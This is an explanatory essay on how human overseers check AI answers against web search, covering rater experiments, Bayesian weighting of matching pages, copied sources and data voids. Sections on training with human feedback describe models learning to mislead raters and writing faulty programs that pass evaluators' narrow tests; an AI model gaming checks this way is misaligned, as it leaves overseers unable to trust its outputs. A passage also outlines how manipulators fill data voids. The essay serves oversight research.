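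Seeing the AI's answer may therefore move people's accuracy closer to the AI's, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, and Recchia and colleagues recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random.

### A comparison without the web

In Study 1, the same team had 192 people answer four questions each, again on law, medicine and Lojban. Participants could question a chatbot based on the older GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked but were not allowed to look anything up. The chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for people who used it, so they too would have done better by accepting its answers.

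In Study 1, people's log odds rose by 1.51 for the chatbot's right answers and by 0.80 for its wrong ones. That gap of 0.71 is almost the same as the 0.72 in Study 2's condition without guidelines, where people had the web. The comparison is rough because the models, people and questions differed. People in Study 1 could also see that the chatbot sometimes contradicted itself when asked again, a clue that a fixed written answer can't give. Still, these results give no evidence that people told right answers from wrong ones better after 20 minutes on the web than after a few minutes of cross-examination.

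Half of the people in Study 1 first read AI-written arguments for both options. They shifted less towards the chatbot's answer than the other half did, and they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the accuracy analysis, so the result needs replicating, but it fits the idea that people accept errors partly because they look at only one side.

### When people decide for themselves whether to check

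Participants in Study 2 had to search. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot was wrong half the time, and people could choose whether to check its answers.

The researchers tested whether people who looked at more sources were more often correct. The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that people who looked at more sources of that type were more likely to be right, after adjusting for factors such as their trust in chatbots. Each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, which is about 2.7 pages for ordinary websites and 1.8 for AI sources. AI sources include other chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Asterisks mark the statistically significant results.

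| Activity | All answers | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visiting ordinary web pages | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| Consulting other AI sources | 1.22* | 1.70* | 1.12 |
| Sending messages to the chatbot | 1.22* | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Visiting ordinary web pages didn't predict how accurate people were, either when the chatbot was right or when it was wrong. For its wrong answers, the plausible range for the odds ratio was about 0.8 to 1.4, so a moderate benefit or a small harm could have gone undetected.

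Consulting other AI sources predicted higher accuracy overall, but mostly because of the questions the chatbot got right. On those questions, seeing the same answer from a second AI source probably reduced under-reliance by reassuring people who would otherwise have rejected a correct answer. When the chatbot was wrong, the link was weaker and not statistically significant, so there is little sign that other AI sources helped people catch errors.

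Yazan and colleagues suggest that people could verify answers with other AI tools, though another of their analyses gives a reason for caution. People who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of them than usual. The higher accuracy may come from the kind of person who uses several AI tools rather than from using them on a particular question.

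The results for ordinary web pages don't show what checking does either, because people chose whether to check. Most participants opened ordinary pages either for every question or for none, and these two groups may differ in many ways. If people search mostly when they are unsure, searching could help them and still show no link with accuracy. Comparing each person's answers with one another removes lasting differences between people, and there was still no link for ordinary pages. But people may have searched more on the questions they found difficult.

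Choosing wrong answers from misleading search results also made searching look less useful than it often is. In Study 2, by contrast, the mistakes were the model's own, and participants couldn't find the questions online. Searching didn't reliably expose the AI's errors in either experiment.

One of the "wrong" answers is also debatable. The question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Yazan and colleagues counted 2009 (France) as correct and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, but they note that 2000 would be right if the question had asked who first declared it a human right. Participants did worst on this question by far, yet their average confidence was 7.5 out of 10, not far below the 8.0 they gave on two of the easier questions.

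Participants rated their confidence only once per question, so this experiment can't show whether searching made them surer. But when the chatbot was wrong, people who accepted its answer tended to be a little less confident than people who rejected it. This counts slightly against the idea that searching makes people surer of wrong answers, since many of those who accepted an error seem to have still had some doubts.

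People caught more errors when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they also rejected more of its right answers, so they were largely just more suspicious in general. It is also uncertain whether they judged the question to be hard before or after they found the error. Participants rated the difficulty after answering, and someone who had just found a page that contradicted the chatbot would naturally say the question was hard for it.

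Half of the participants used a friendly version of the chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They accepted wrong answers more often than people with the neutral version, though there was no clear difference in how often the two groups looked at other sources. Yazan and colleagues suspect that a friendly tone makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when they find conflicting information.

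### Medical questions and the case for searching

An older experiment is more favourable to web search. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Most participants saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, an AI search assistant, and half of these answers were wrong. The rest saw no AI answers. Everyone could use any other source.

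Yazan and colleagues summarise this study as showing that web search reduced blind agreement with the AI and made people more accurate. The clearest support for searching comes from the group without AI, who reported doing their own internet search for about 93% of the questions and were right 74% of the time. People who saw AI answers with no expressions of doubt reported doing their own search for only 19% of the questions and were right 64% of the time.

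Because exactly half of the AI's answers were right, we can use each group's accuracy and overall agreement with the AI to estimate how often it agreed with right and wrong answers. The rate for wrong answers is agreement minus accuracy, plus 50 points. The rate for right answers is agreement plus accuracy, minus 50 points. People who saw the AI's answers agreed with them 81% of the time, so they accepted roughly 95% of the right ones and 67% of the wrong ones. The group without AI reached the same answer as the AI 58% of the time, so they matched about 83% of the right ones and 34% of the wrong ones. These figures are rough because the percentages come from a statistical model, but the groups differed greatly in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two rates was about 28 points for people who saw the AI's answers and 48 points for those who didn't.

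This shows that people can do well by searching if they haven't seen an AI answer first, but not that searching corrects people who have. In this experiment, people who saw the AI's answer largely skipped the search. An overseer who doesn't search can't become surer of a mistake by searching, but may still accept the mistake.

Kim and colleagues also randomly varied how certain the AI sounded, which encouraged some people to check its answers. In one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". People in this group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of these answers and 23% of the others. They agreed with the uncertain answers less often (73% against 80%) and were right slightly more often (76% against 74%), but both of these differences could be due to chance. The wording can also make people doubt an answer without searching, so the effect of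 the extra searching is unclear.

The experiments with medical and legal questions suggest that the effect of seeing an AI's answer first depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. People who searched without an AI answer were right 74% of the time in Kim and colleagues' study and 73% in Recchia and colleagues' small group. People who saw the AI's answer first were less accurate than that when the AI was right half the time, and about as accurate when it was right three quarters of the time. With a model that is right far more often, people would probably score higher by seeing its answers first, but they might still accept most of its remaining mistakes.

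### Stronger models and trained raters

None of these experiments used a current model. Yazan and colleagues used GPT-4.1, the newest of the four. Their study also showed how quickly such evidence ages. They had planned to take their questions from a public collection of cases in which two AI systems had both given bad answers. But newer models answered most of them correctly, so the team had to write five of the six questions themselves.

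A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so overseers have fewer wrong answers to become sure of. But if the easy mistakes disappear first, the rest may be harder to find. People may also trust the model more and search less critically. These experiments don't show how these effects would combine, and their percentages can't be assumed to hold for today's chatbots.

As models improve, people's own knowledge also helps on fewer questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, part of this success may have come from people giving their own answer when they already knew it and accepting the chatbot's answer otherwise.

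It's also uncertain how far the results apply to trained raters. The freelancers in Study 2 were carefully selected and had more time than some raters get, but they mostly didn't know the subjects they judged. Recchia and colleagues warn that the bias may not carry over to expert judges or to answers that are easier to check. A surgeon would know which claims in an answer about surgery matter, and might notice at once that a page supports only a side point. The guidelines failed, but training might still help, since experts found most of the advice in those guidelines unhelpful.

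A better test would show everyone the same AI answers, randomly assign some people to search, and record everyone's confidence twice. Two of the false-news experiments compared randomly assigned searchers and non-searchers in much this way. But everyone searched in Study 2, and people chose whether to search in the other two experiments with web access, so the effect of searching after seeing an AI answer is still not well isolated.

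## How much should a matching web page raise confidence in an AI answer?

The freelancers in Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues had some reason to become more confident in the AI's answers, because a web page that agrees with an answer is usually evidence for it. How much more confident they should have become depends on how often the same search would have found support for a wrong answer, which they couldn't see.

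### What one matching page is worth

Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, as the one in that study was, and an overseer searches the web for a page that agrees with each answer. Suppose also that the search finds a match for 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 675 of the 750 right ones and 50 of the 250 wrong ones get a match. Since 675 of the 725 matched answers are right, a match should raise the overseer's confidence from 75% to 93%.

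Now suppose that many pages contain the same errors as the AI, so that 70% of its wrong answers get a match. Then 175 wrong answers and 675 right ones have a match, and an overseer who sees a match should be only 79% sure that the answer is right. The overseer can't tell which of the two cases applies from what is on the screen.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these figures directly if we write it in odds:

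odds after the match = odds before × P(match | right) / P(match | wrong).

Here P(match | right) is the probability of a match if the answer is right. A confidence of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. In the first case the fraction is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which raises the odds to 13.5 to 1, or 93%. In the second it is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, which raises them to only 3.9 to 1, or 79%. A match should raise confidence only to the extent that it is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

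| Share of wrong answers that get a match | Confidence after a match | Confidence after no match |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 93% | 27% |
| 40% | 87% | 33% |
| 70% | 79% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% |

The last column shows what an overseer misses by treating a failed search as inconclusive. When searches find a match for 70% of wrong answers, finding one should raise confidence by only 4 points, but failing to find one should lower it by 25.

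Nobody can get the 20% or the 70% from a page of search results. A company could estimate the figure by giving raters answers that experts already know are wrong, having them search the web, and counting how often they find support.

### Why wrong answers find support

The 20% rate is plausible if the web pages' errors are independent of the AI's, meaning they don't share a cause. Independent errors seldom match when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a page is wrong 10% of the time. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the page will match an AI's mistake 10% of the time. With ten equally likely wrong answers, such as ten wrong dates, it will match only 1% of the time. A matching date or dosage is therefore much better evidence than a matching "yes", provided the sources are independent.

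A web page that matches an AI's wrong answer often isn't independent evidence, because the model learned the error from the web. If a model adds up a column of figures wrongly, few pages will contain the same wrong total. But if it repeats a mistake about elephants and mirrors that it learned online, a search may lead back to the same kind of page. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different families of models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, which is consistent with overlapping training data but doesn't prove it. AI-written web pages can add another shared source of error.

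Searching with words from the AI's answer can also create a match, as it did for the rater who searched for elephants. This makes little difference for right answers, because 90% of them already get a match, but the match rate for wrong answers has much more room to rise.

A check can catch far more errors when the checker writes down its own answer first. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model judge answers to school maths problems, using wrong answers that earlier training had made persuasive. When told to recompute the solution and compare, the judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the other answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, so it had the ability to catch the errors in both cases.

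An overseer could do something similar by searching for the question, writing down what the pages say, and only then comparing that with the AI's answer. Zhou didn't test this on people. The method also needs a checker who can find the right answer. On coding problems, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge's verdicts worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Even with neutral search words, an overseer may read an unclear page as support. Suppose searches find clear matches at the original rates of 90% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, and half of the remaining searches return an unclear page. An overseer who counts every unclear page as a match will find support for 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A match should then raise confidence to 83% instead of 93%, although the pages are the same as before. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly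 trained judges may assume that a model is very competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. That assumption would make them more likely to read unclear pages in the model's favour.

### Pages that copy one another

An overseer who finds a second matching page will probably feel surer. If they treat the two pages as independent and use the 20% rate, they multiply the odds by 4.5 twice and get 98%. But if the second page is a copy of the first, it would agree with the first whether the answer was right or wrong, so it adds no evidence. In the case where 70% of wrong answers get a match, the right figure is still 79%. An overseer who feels 98% sure will expect about 2 errors in 100 such answers and get about 21. With five matching pages, the same mistake would raise their confidence to 99.98%.

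In general, once the overseer has seen the first page, the second multiplies the odds by

P(second matches | first matches, right) / P(second matches | first matches, wrong).

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses this ratio to ask when a layperson should give weight to the number of experts who agree. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru but adds no evidence. A follower who adopts the guru's opinion only 40% of the time, whether it is true or false, also adds none, because the ratio is 0.4 / 0.4 and the odds stay the same. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Two newspapers that print the same agency report without checking it are also non-discriminating reflectors, however good their reputations are.

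The second page adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false, so its author must have had some chance of catching an error. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The author may have reached the conclusion independently, for example through another experiment or a first-hand observation. Or the author may have started from the first source but examined its reasons critically, and would have rejected the claim if those reasons had been inadequate. A careful fact-check can therefore be good evidence even though its author began with the claim.

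More web pages from a common source can't justify certainty in an AI answer. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real jurors respond to shared evidence instead of directly to the facts. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help. Likewise, finding twenty web pages that all rest on one report doesn't help an overseer if the report is misleading.

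People seem to be bad at allowing for shared sources. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people made-up news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four articles in favour, each citing a different expert, and one against. A second group read the same set, except that all four favourable articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Compared with the third group, confidence was 15 points higher on a 100-point scale in the first group and 13 points higher in the second. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

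The readers were good at picking out afterwards which experts the articles had cited, so they hadn't overlooked the repeated name. But they might reasonably have assumed that four journalists had each vetted the expert, which would have been Goldman's second route. So Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays about a Swedish tax, written by students who couldn't have verified anything, and got almost the same result. They also describe a real case in which more than 80% of the climate-denial blogs in one study relied on a single person, who had done no relevant research.

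*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* is somewhat more encouraging. In its two experiments, which used a mock social media feed, people gave repeated and independent sources similar weight after a few posts, but gave independent sources more weight as the number of posts grew. An overseer who opens two or three pages is closer to the situation with few posts.

Sharing a source is only one kind of dependence. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, compare two doctors who use the same test results, two who have talked to each other, and two who only trained in the same way. Research they review suggests that people overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence but judge the effect of a shared background more accurately. They also point out that varied evidence isn't always stronger. Repeated readings from one unfamiliar instrument can show that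 it doesn't just produce noise, and this may be stronger evidence than a reading from a second instrument. This doesn't justify counting copied web pages as extra evidence, because a copy is not a new reading.

### The errors that survive a check

A check also changes the mix of errors that remain. Suppose 50 of the 250 wrong answers in the example are widespread errors, which a search supports 80% of the time, and the other 200 are errors that few pages contain, which a search supports 5% of the time. Together these give the original 20% rate. If the overseer discards every answer without a match and then searches again for those that remain, opening different pages each time, the results are as follows.

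| Search | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers caught | Share caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Second | 50 | about 18 | 35% |
| Third | about 32 | about 7 | 21% |

Widespread errors make up 20% of the wrong answers at the start and 80% of those left after the first search, which is why the second search catches so few. A second match should raise confidence from 93% to about 95%, not to the 98% an overseer would reach by using the 20% rate again. If the second search returns the same pages as the first, it will catch almost nothing. A company that pays a second rater to repeat the first one's web check may therefore catch far fewer errors than it expects.

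Zhou's study gives an example of this kind of selection. A small language model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. When the judge saw only one program, its approval rate was 20 percentage points above the share of programs that worked. When it chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, although 29% of the chosen programs worked, barely more than the 27% with a single program. Having more candidates mostly led the judge to programs whose faults it couldn't detect.

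### Does training on human ratings select errors that raters miss?

Training could produce the same effect on a larger scale. If raters penalise the errors they catch and reward the ones they miss, a model that learns from their ratings may keep making the errors they miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. When a model had been trained with a general model of human preferences, people accepted 70% of its wrong answers about stories, up from 47% before training. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The models' accuracy hardly improved.

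Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind the story results and found two serious faults. The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the model that gave out the rewards never saw the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When they fixed both faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strongly ordinary training creates one.

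The programming result is closer to a web check. Wen and colleagues noticed that people tested programs with only two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and had fewer of the common errors people look for. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Still, the result illustrates how training a model to pass a narrow check can produce errors that the check misses.

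Models released between 2020 and 2023 changed in a way that fits this account. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 of them. Early ones often avoided questions. Larger ones that developers had refined, in some cases with human feedback, were right more often but also gave many more plausible wrong answers. People frequently overlooked these models' errors on hard questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because a model that stops avoiding hard questions will make more mistakes on them anyway.

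The clearest evidence comes from training against AI judges, where researchers can measure every verdict. In Zhou's main experiment, a model learned from its own judgments of its answers to maths problems, without an answer key. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval didn't drift away from accuracy. But Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning at length, and a more accurate model has fewer errors to select from. In a test where the model could reason and started out right 84% of the time, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points.

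There is also evidence that selected errors don't spread far. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using other language models as judges. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The students had mostly memorised individual errors that the judge had let through.

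A judge's systematic mistakes spread to the student model it trained. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. On questions that were not in its training, the student then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could previously name. Raters who check answers on the web might cause a similar effect if they reject right answers on subjects that few pages cover, though nobody in this study searched the web.

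### When some confirmation is better than none

A matching page helps the overseer, if only slightly, when two conditions hold. The match must be more likely if the answer is right than if it is wrong, given everything the overseer has already seen, and the overseer must give it no more weight than this difference justifies. Even the poor web check in the example, where 70% of wrong answers get a match, justifies raising confidence from 75% to 79%.

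A copied page fails the first condition, and some matches should lower confidence. Suppose few pages state the truth about a question and many repeat a popular error, so that 40% of right answers have a matching page but 70% of wrong answers do. An overseer who was 75% sure of an answer should be only 63% sure after finding a page that agrees, because the odds that the answer is right fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1.

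Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, discusses proofs by Huemer, Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann that, under certain conditions, agreement between reports adds no support for a claim unless each report already supports it by itself. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a post on the blog Fake Nous, uses two witnesses to explain one of these conditions, which is that one witness's testimony must not depend on the other's once we fix whether the claim is true. If websites are independent in this way, ten matching pages from sites that publish claims regardless of their truth support an answer no more than one does, but if each site is even slightly more likely to publish a claim when it is true, ten matches can add up to strong evidence.

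The second condition matters because giving a weak match too much weight can be worse than ignoring it. A common way to score confidence is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Among matched answers in the 70% case, an overseer who stays at 75% scores 0.165 on average, and one who correctly moves to 79% scores 0.163. One who moves to 93% scores 0.182, and one who also counts a copied page and moves to 98% scores 0.199. Using the match correctly improves the score only slightly over not searching, and overcounting it worsens the score by many times that amount.

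## What happens when the web holds little reliable material on a question?

A matching page can count against an answer when few pages state the truth and many repeat an error. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for searches that tend to go wrong in this way. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies the term to searches where the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". These lie between a search for "basketball", which has an almost endless supply of pages, and a search for a random string of letters, which has none. The search engine still returns a page of results, and Bing users go on to the next page for fewer than 3% of queries.

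In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), danah boyd traces the idea of data voids to 2016, when people on online forums were discussing how to capture search terms that hardly anyone used. At the time, boyd writes, search engines never told users when there wasn't enough information.

### Five types of data void

In October 2019 Golebiewski and boyd published a longer report that distinguishes five types. One is breaking news, when millions of people suddenly take an interest in a name that few had ever searched for. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Before news outlets had published much, people on Twitter and Reddit began linking the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Within hours their posts had influenced the first page of search results.

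News coverage eventually fills this kind of void but can arrive late. *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared search activity with news coverage and found that the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa rumour hours or days after most people had stopped searching. Some smaller outlets were faster.

Manipulators can also promote a strategically chosen new term and publish their own pages about it before the public hears it. "Crisis actor" originally meant someone who played a victim in emergency drills. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, conspiracy theorists applied the term to real victims and their families. It stayed obscure until 2018, when CNN interviewed a survivor of the Parkland school shooting who denied being a crisis actor. Many viewers then searched for the phrase. They found conspiracy pages that had built up over several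 years, according to a passage from the 2019 report quoted in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019).

Reliable writers sometimes stop using an outdated term while people still search for it. EC and colleagues give "social justice warriors" as an example. Because search engines favour fresh pages, whoever keeps writing about the term can dominate the results.

With fragmented concepts, searches that describe the same subject in different words return different sets of pages, as with "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles". An overseer may find this type the hardest to notice, because each search returns plenty of results.

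The last type, problematic queries, covers searches such as "did the Holocaust happen?", which return bad pages until someone publishes better ones. The types overlap. In 2018, Golebiewski and boyd classed "black on white crime" as a problematic query, while EC and colleagues list it as a strategic term. The man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 wrote that a Google search for this phrase had led him to a white supremacist website and changed his thinking.

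### How someone fills a void

Golebiewski and boyd use Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people, to show how easily someone could manipulate the results of a rare search. In February 2018 almost nobody searched for the name on Bing, and most of the first page of results came from sites that automatically generate a page for every American town. A manipulator would first publish pages containing the name and raise their ranking with ordinary search-engine optimisation. They would then make people curious about the name, for example by mentioning it on talk radio or editing Wikipedia to say that someone comes from there. People who searched for it would find the manipulator's pages.

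In Sutherland Springs, the manipulators also used journalists by asking them leading questions from fake accounts. Newsweek reported in a headline that Antifa was responsible "according to far-right media". Search engines cut off the end of the headline, so a well-known magazine appeared to confirm the rumour in the search results.

In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues argue that people trust such pages more because they found them by searching. To see how long a void can last, they reconstructed Google's results for Nellie Ohr, whose name appeared in a conspiracy theory about the Trump–Russia investigation in 2017. The results favoured the theory at first. Pages for and against it then competed for the top places, and the ranking took about two years to settle. The reconstruction is approximate because it relies on Google's date filter and on ChatGPT to sort the pages.

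An AI answer that contains an unusual name or phrase can steer an overseer into a void without anyone intending it.

### Why reliable publishers leave voids open

Reliable publishers rarely use the vocabulary of a false claim. According to Golebiewski and boyd, nobody outside white supremacist communities made websites using the phrase "black on white crime" until the Charleston murders brought news coverage. White nationalists then moved to another phrase with little reliable material, "white victims of crimes by blacks". The "engineered famine" searches in Aslett and colleagues' study 5 returned poor results for a similar reason.

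Fact-checks could fill some of these gaps, but fact-checkers have limited time and tend to choose claims that have already spread, so they never check most false claims. A published correction is even less likely for a chatbot's mistake, which may have reached only one person. Journalists also have a reason to ignore an obscure rumour, since debunking it can prompt people to search for it, as the CNN interview did.

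Some false claims are especially hard to check because they concern something that never happened. Pickr's *Australian sites part of a misinformation effort breaking search* describes websites that reported an invented national rule requiring Australian drivers to keep their headlights on at all times. Google's AI summary repeated the claim. Road authorities publish existing rules and have little reason to deny one that nobody has proposed, so until someone debunks the story, a search may find only pages that repeat it.

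### Which AI answers lead into a void?

Language models sometimes invent a technical term, a court case or a journal article. A search for it will often find no exact match, which can be a useful warning. The warning is stronger if a real term, case or article would have left a trace online. In the hypothetical examples below, an overseer is 75% sure of an AI's claim before searching.

| Claim being checked | True claims with a matching page | False claims with a matching page | Confidence after a match | Confidence after no match |
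|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A journal article exists | 98% | 2% | 99% | 6% |
| An obscure detail, with the void empty | 30% | 2% | 98% | 68% |
| An obscure detail, with the void full of false pages | 30% | 60% | 60% | 84% |

If the overseer can't find a journal article, it almost certainly doesn't exist. But they learn little from failing to find an obscure detail on a topic with little reliable material, because most true details of that kind have no page either. The danger is greatest when someone has filled the gap with unreliable pages. A page that matches the AI's answer should then lower the overseer's confidence from 75% to 60%, but it looks just like a page that would justify 98% confidence if no one had filled the gap.

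The web can also go quickly from having no pages about a term to having many. Nieman Lab recalls a 2004 contest to reach the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web until the organisers announced it. Competitors soon flooded the web with pages about it. If people start to repeat a term that a chatbot invented, a later search may find their pages and make the term look real.

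Questions about obscure details are risky even when the broader subject is well covered. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. Sadeghi (2025) says in *AI and Data Voids* that the name had previously been linked only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. The Danish military denied having any such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story as fact. By contrast, international media had covered the Bucha massacre heavily, and all the leading chatbots tested except China's DeepSeek correctly described it as a Russian atrocity. Answers about events from the past few hours carry a similar risk to those about obscure details, because reporters may not yet have confirmed what happened.

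The evidence on small languages is mixed. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, in languages such as Gaelic, Finnish and Danish. But *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) found the opposite in 18,263 answers from AI search assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers.

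Reliable material can be scarce even in Russian, which has far more web pages than Latvian. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a language model, notes that Russian-language pages on some topics are especially likely to give only the state's view because the law suppresses other views. An overseer checking an answer in Russian may therefore find many pages that agree but very little independent evidence.

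### Google's warning banners

Search engines could help by warning users that they have reached a data void. Google has used three banners for this: one for results that may be unreliable, one for results that don't match the query well, and one for results that are changing quickly. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) measured how often these banners appeared by running 1.4 million queries on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The queries came from search links that people had shared on social media.

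About 1% of the queries produced a banner, and at least 97.9% of those banners warned only that the results were a poor match for the query. The banner warning of unreliable results appeared on 0.021% of queries in the first round and 0.015% in the second. By the third round it had disappeared, although the average quality of the results had hardly changed. Many of the searches that had once triggered it still returned low-quality sites.

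The warning was also erratic while it lasted. In June 2024 the team took 301 queries that had triggered it and repeated them about every four hours. On average, 3.2% of the queries that showed the warning in one round no longer showed it in the next. The warning never appeared when a query restricted the search to a particular website, even one with the lowest possible quality score. Someone who wanted to send people to bad pages could avoid the warning by sharing a link to such a search.

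Robertson and colleagues trained a model on Google's choices of which results to mark with a warning banner, then used it to look for other results that deserved one. The model found 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. A simpler test, based on the average quality score of the websites, gave a similar total. But only 17.9% of the results that Google had marked in the first round counted as voids by this test, so Google and the researchers were partly measuring different things. People had shared these queries on social media, so the audit doesn't show how often ordinary searches lead to a void, but it does show that an overseer could not treat a missing banner as a sign that the results were reliable.

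### How the wording of a search changes Google's AI overviews

Many people now read an AI overview, the summary above Google's search results, before they open any page. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, compared the overviews for neutral and conspiratorial searches about two theories during one week in January 2026. The "chemtrails" theory, which dates from the 1990s, is that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather or climate programme. The newer one is that "15-minute cities", an idea in urban planning, are a plot to monitor and control residents.

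Overviews differed noticeably when a search's wording suggested that the searcher believed a conspiracy theory ("15 minute city segregation" rather than "15-minute cities", for example), especially for less familiar claims. Most overviews for these searches rejected the theory, but often only called it misinformation without explaining why. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

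The results for chemtrails may be better because Google demoted problematic pages on the subject after researchers criticised the company in 2015. The study covered only two topics, so it can't establish this. Google told The Conversation, a news and analysis site, that its overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". Because of this matching, the overviews can mislead an overseer who searches with a slanted phrase copied from an AI answer.

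Wording affects chatbots in a similar way. For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) sent a total of 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. A chatbot that cited a source did not necessarily endorse it.

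### Do chatbots repeat propaganda because of seeding or because of voids?

In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest, according to infoDOCKET (2025). NewsGuard suspected "LLM grooming", which means deliberately flooding the web with false stories to get them into chatbots' training data or search results.

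In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested whether data voids were a better explanation than grooming. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, and these drew 14 of the citations. Another five closely followed very specific Pravda stories, some too obscure for anyone to have publicly debunked, and drew the other 20. Three questions about widely debunked claims drew none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain this pattern better than successful seeding, which would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

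But seeding could produce the same pattern, because seeded pages are most visible where they have no competition. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that this one did, because Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but a campaign that publishes indiscriminately in bulk will also fill some voids.

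Citations are also a poor test of whether false stories entered the training data, because a model can repeat something it learned in training without linking to it. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so most of the 21 false answers must have had another cause, which the study doesn't identify.

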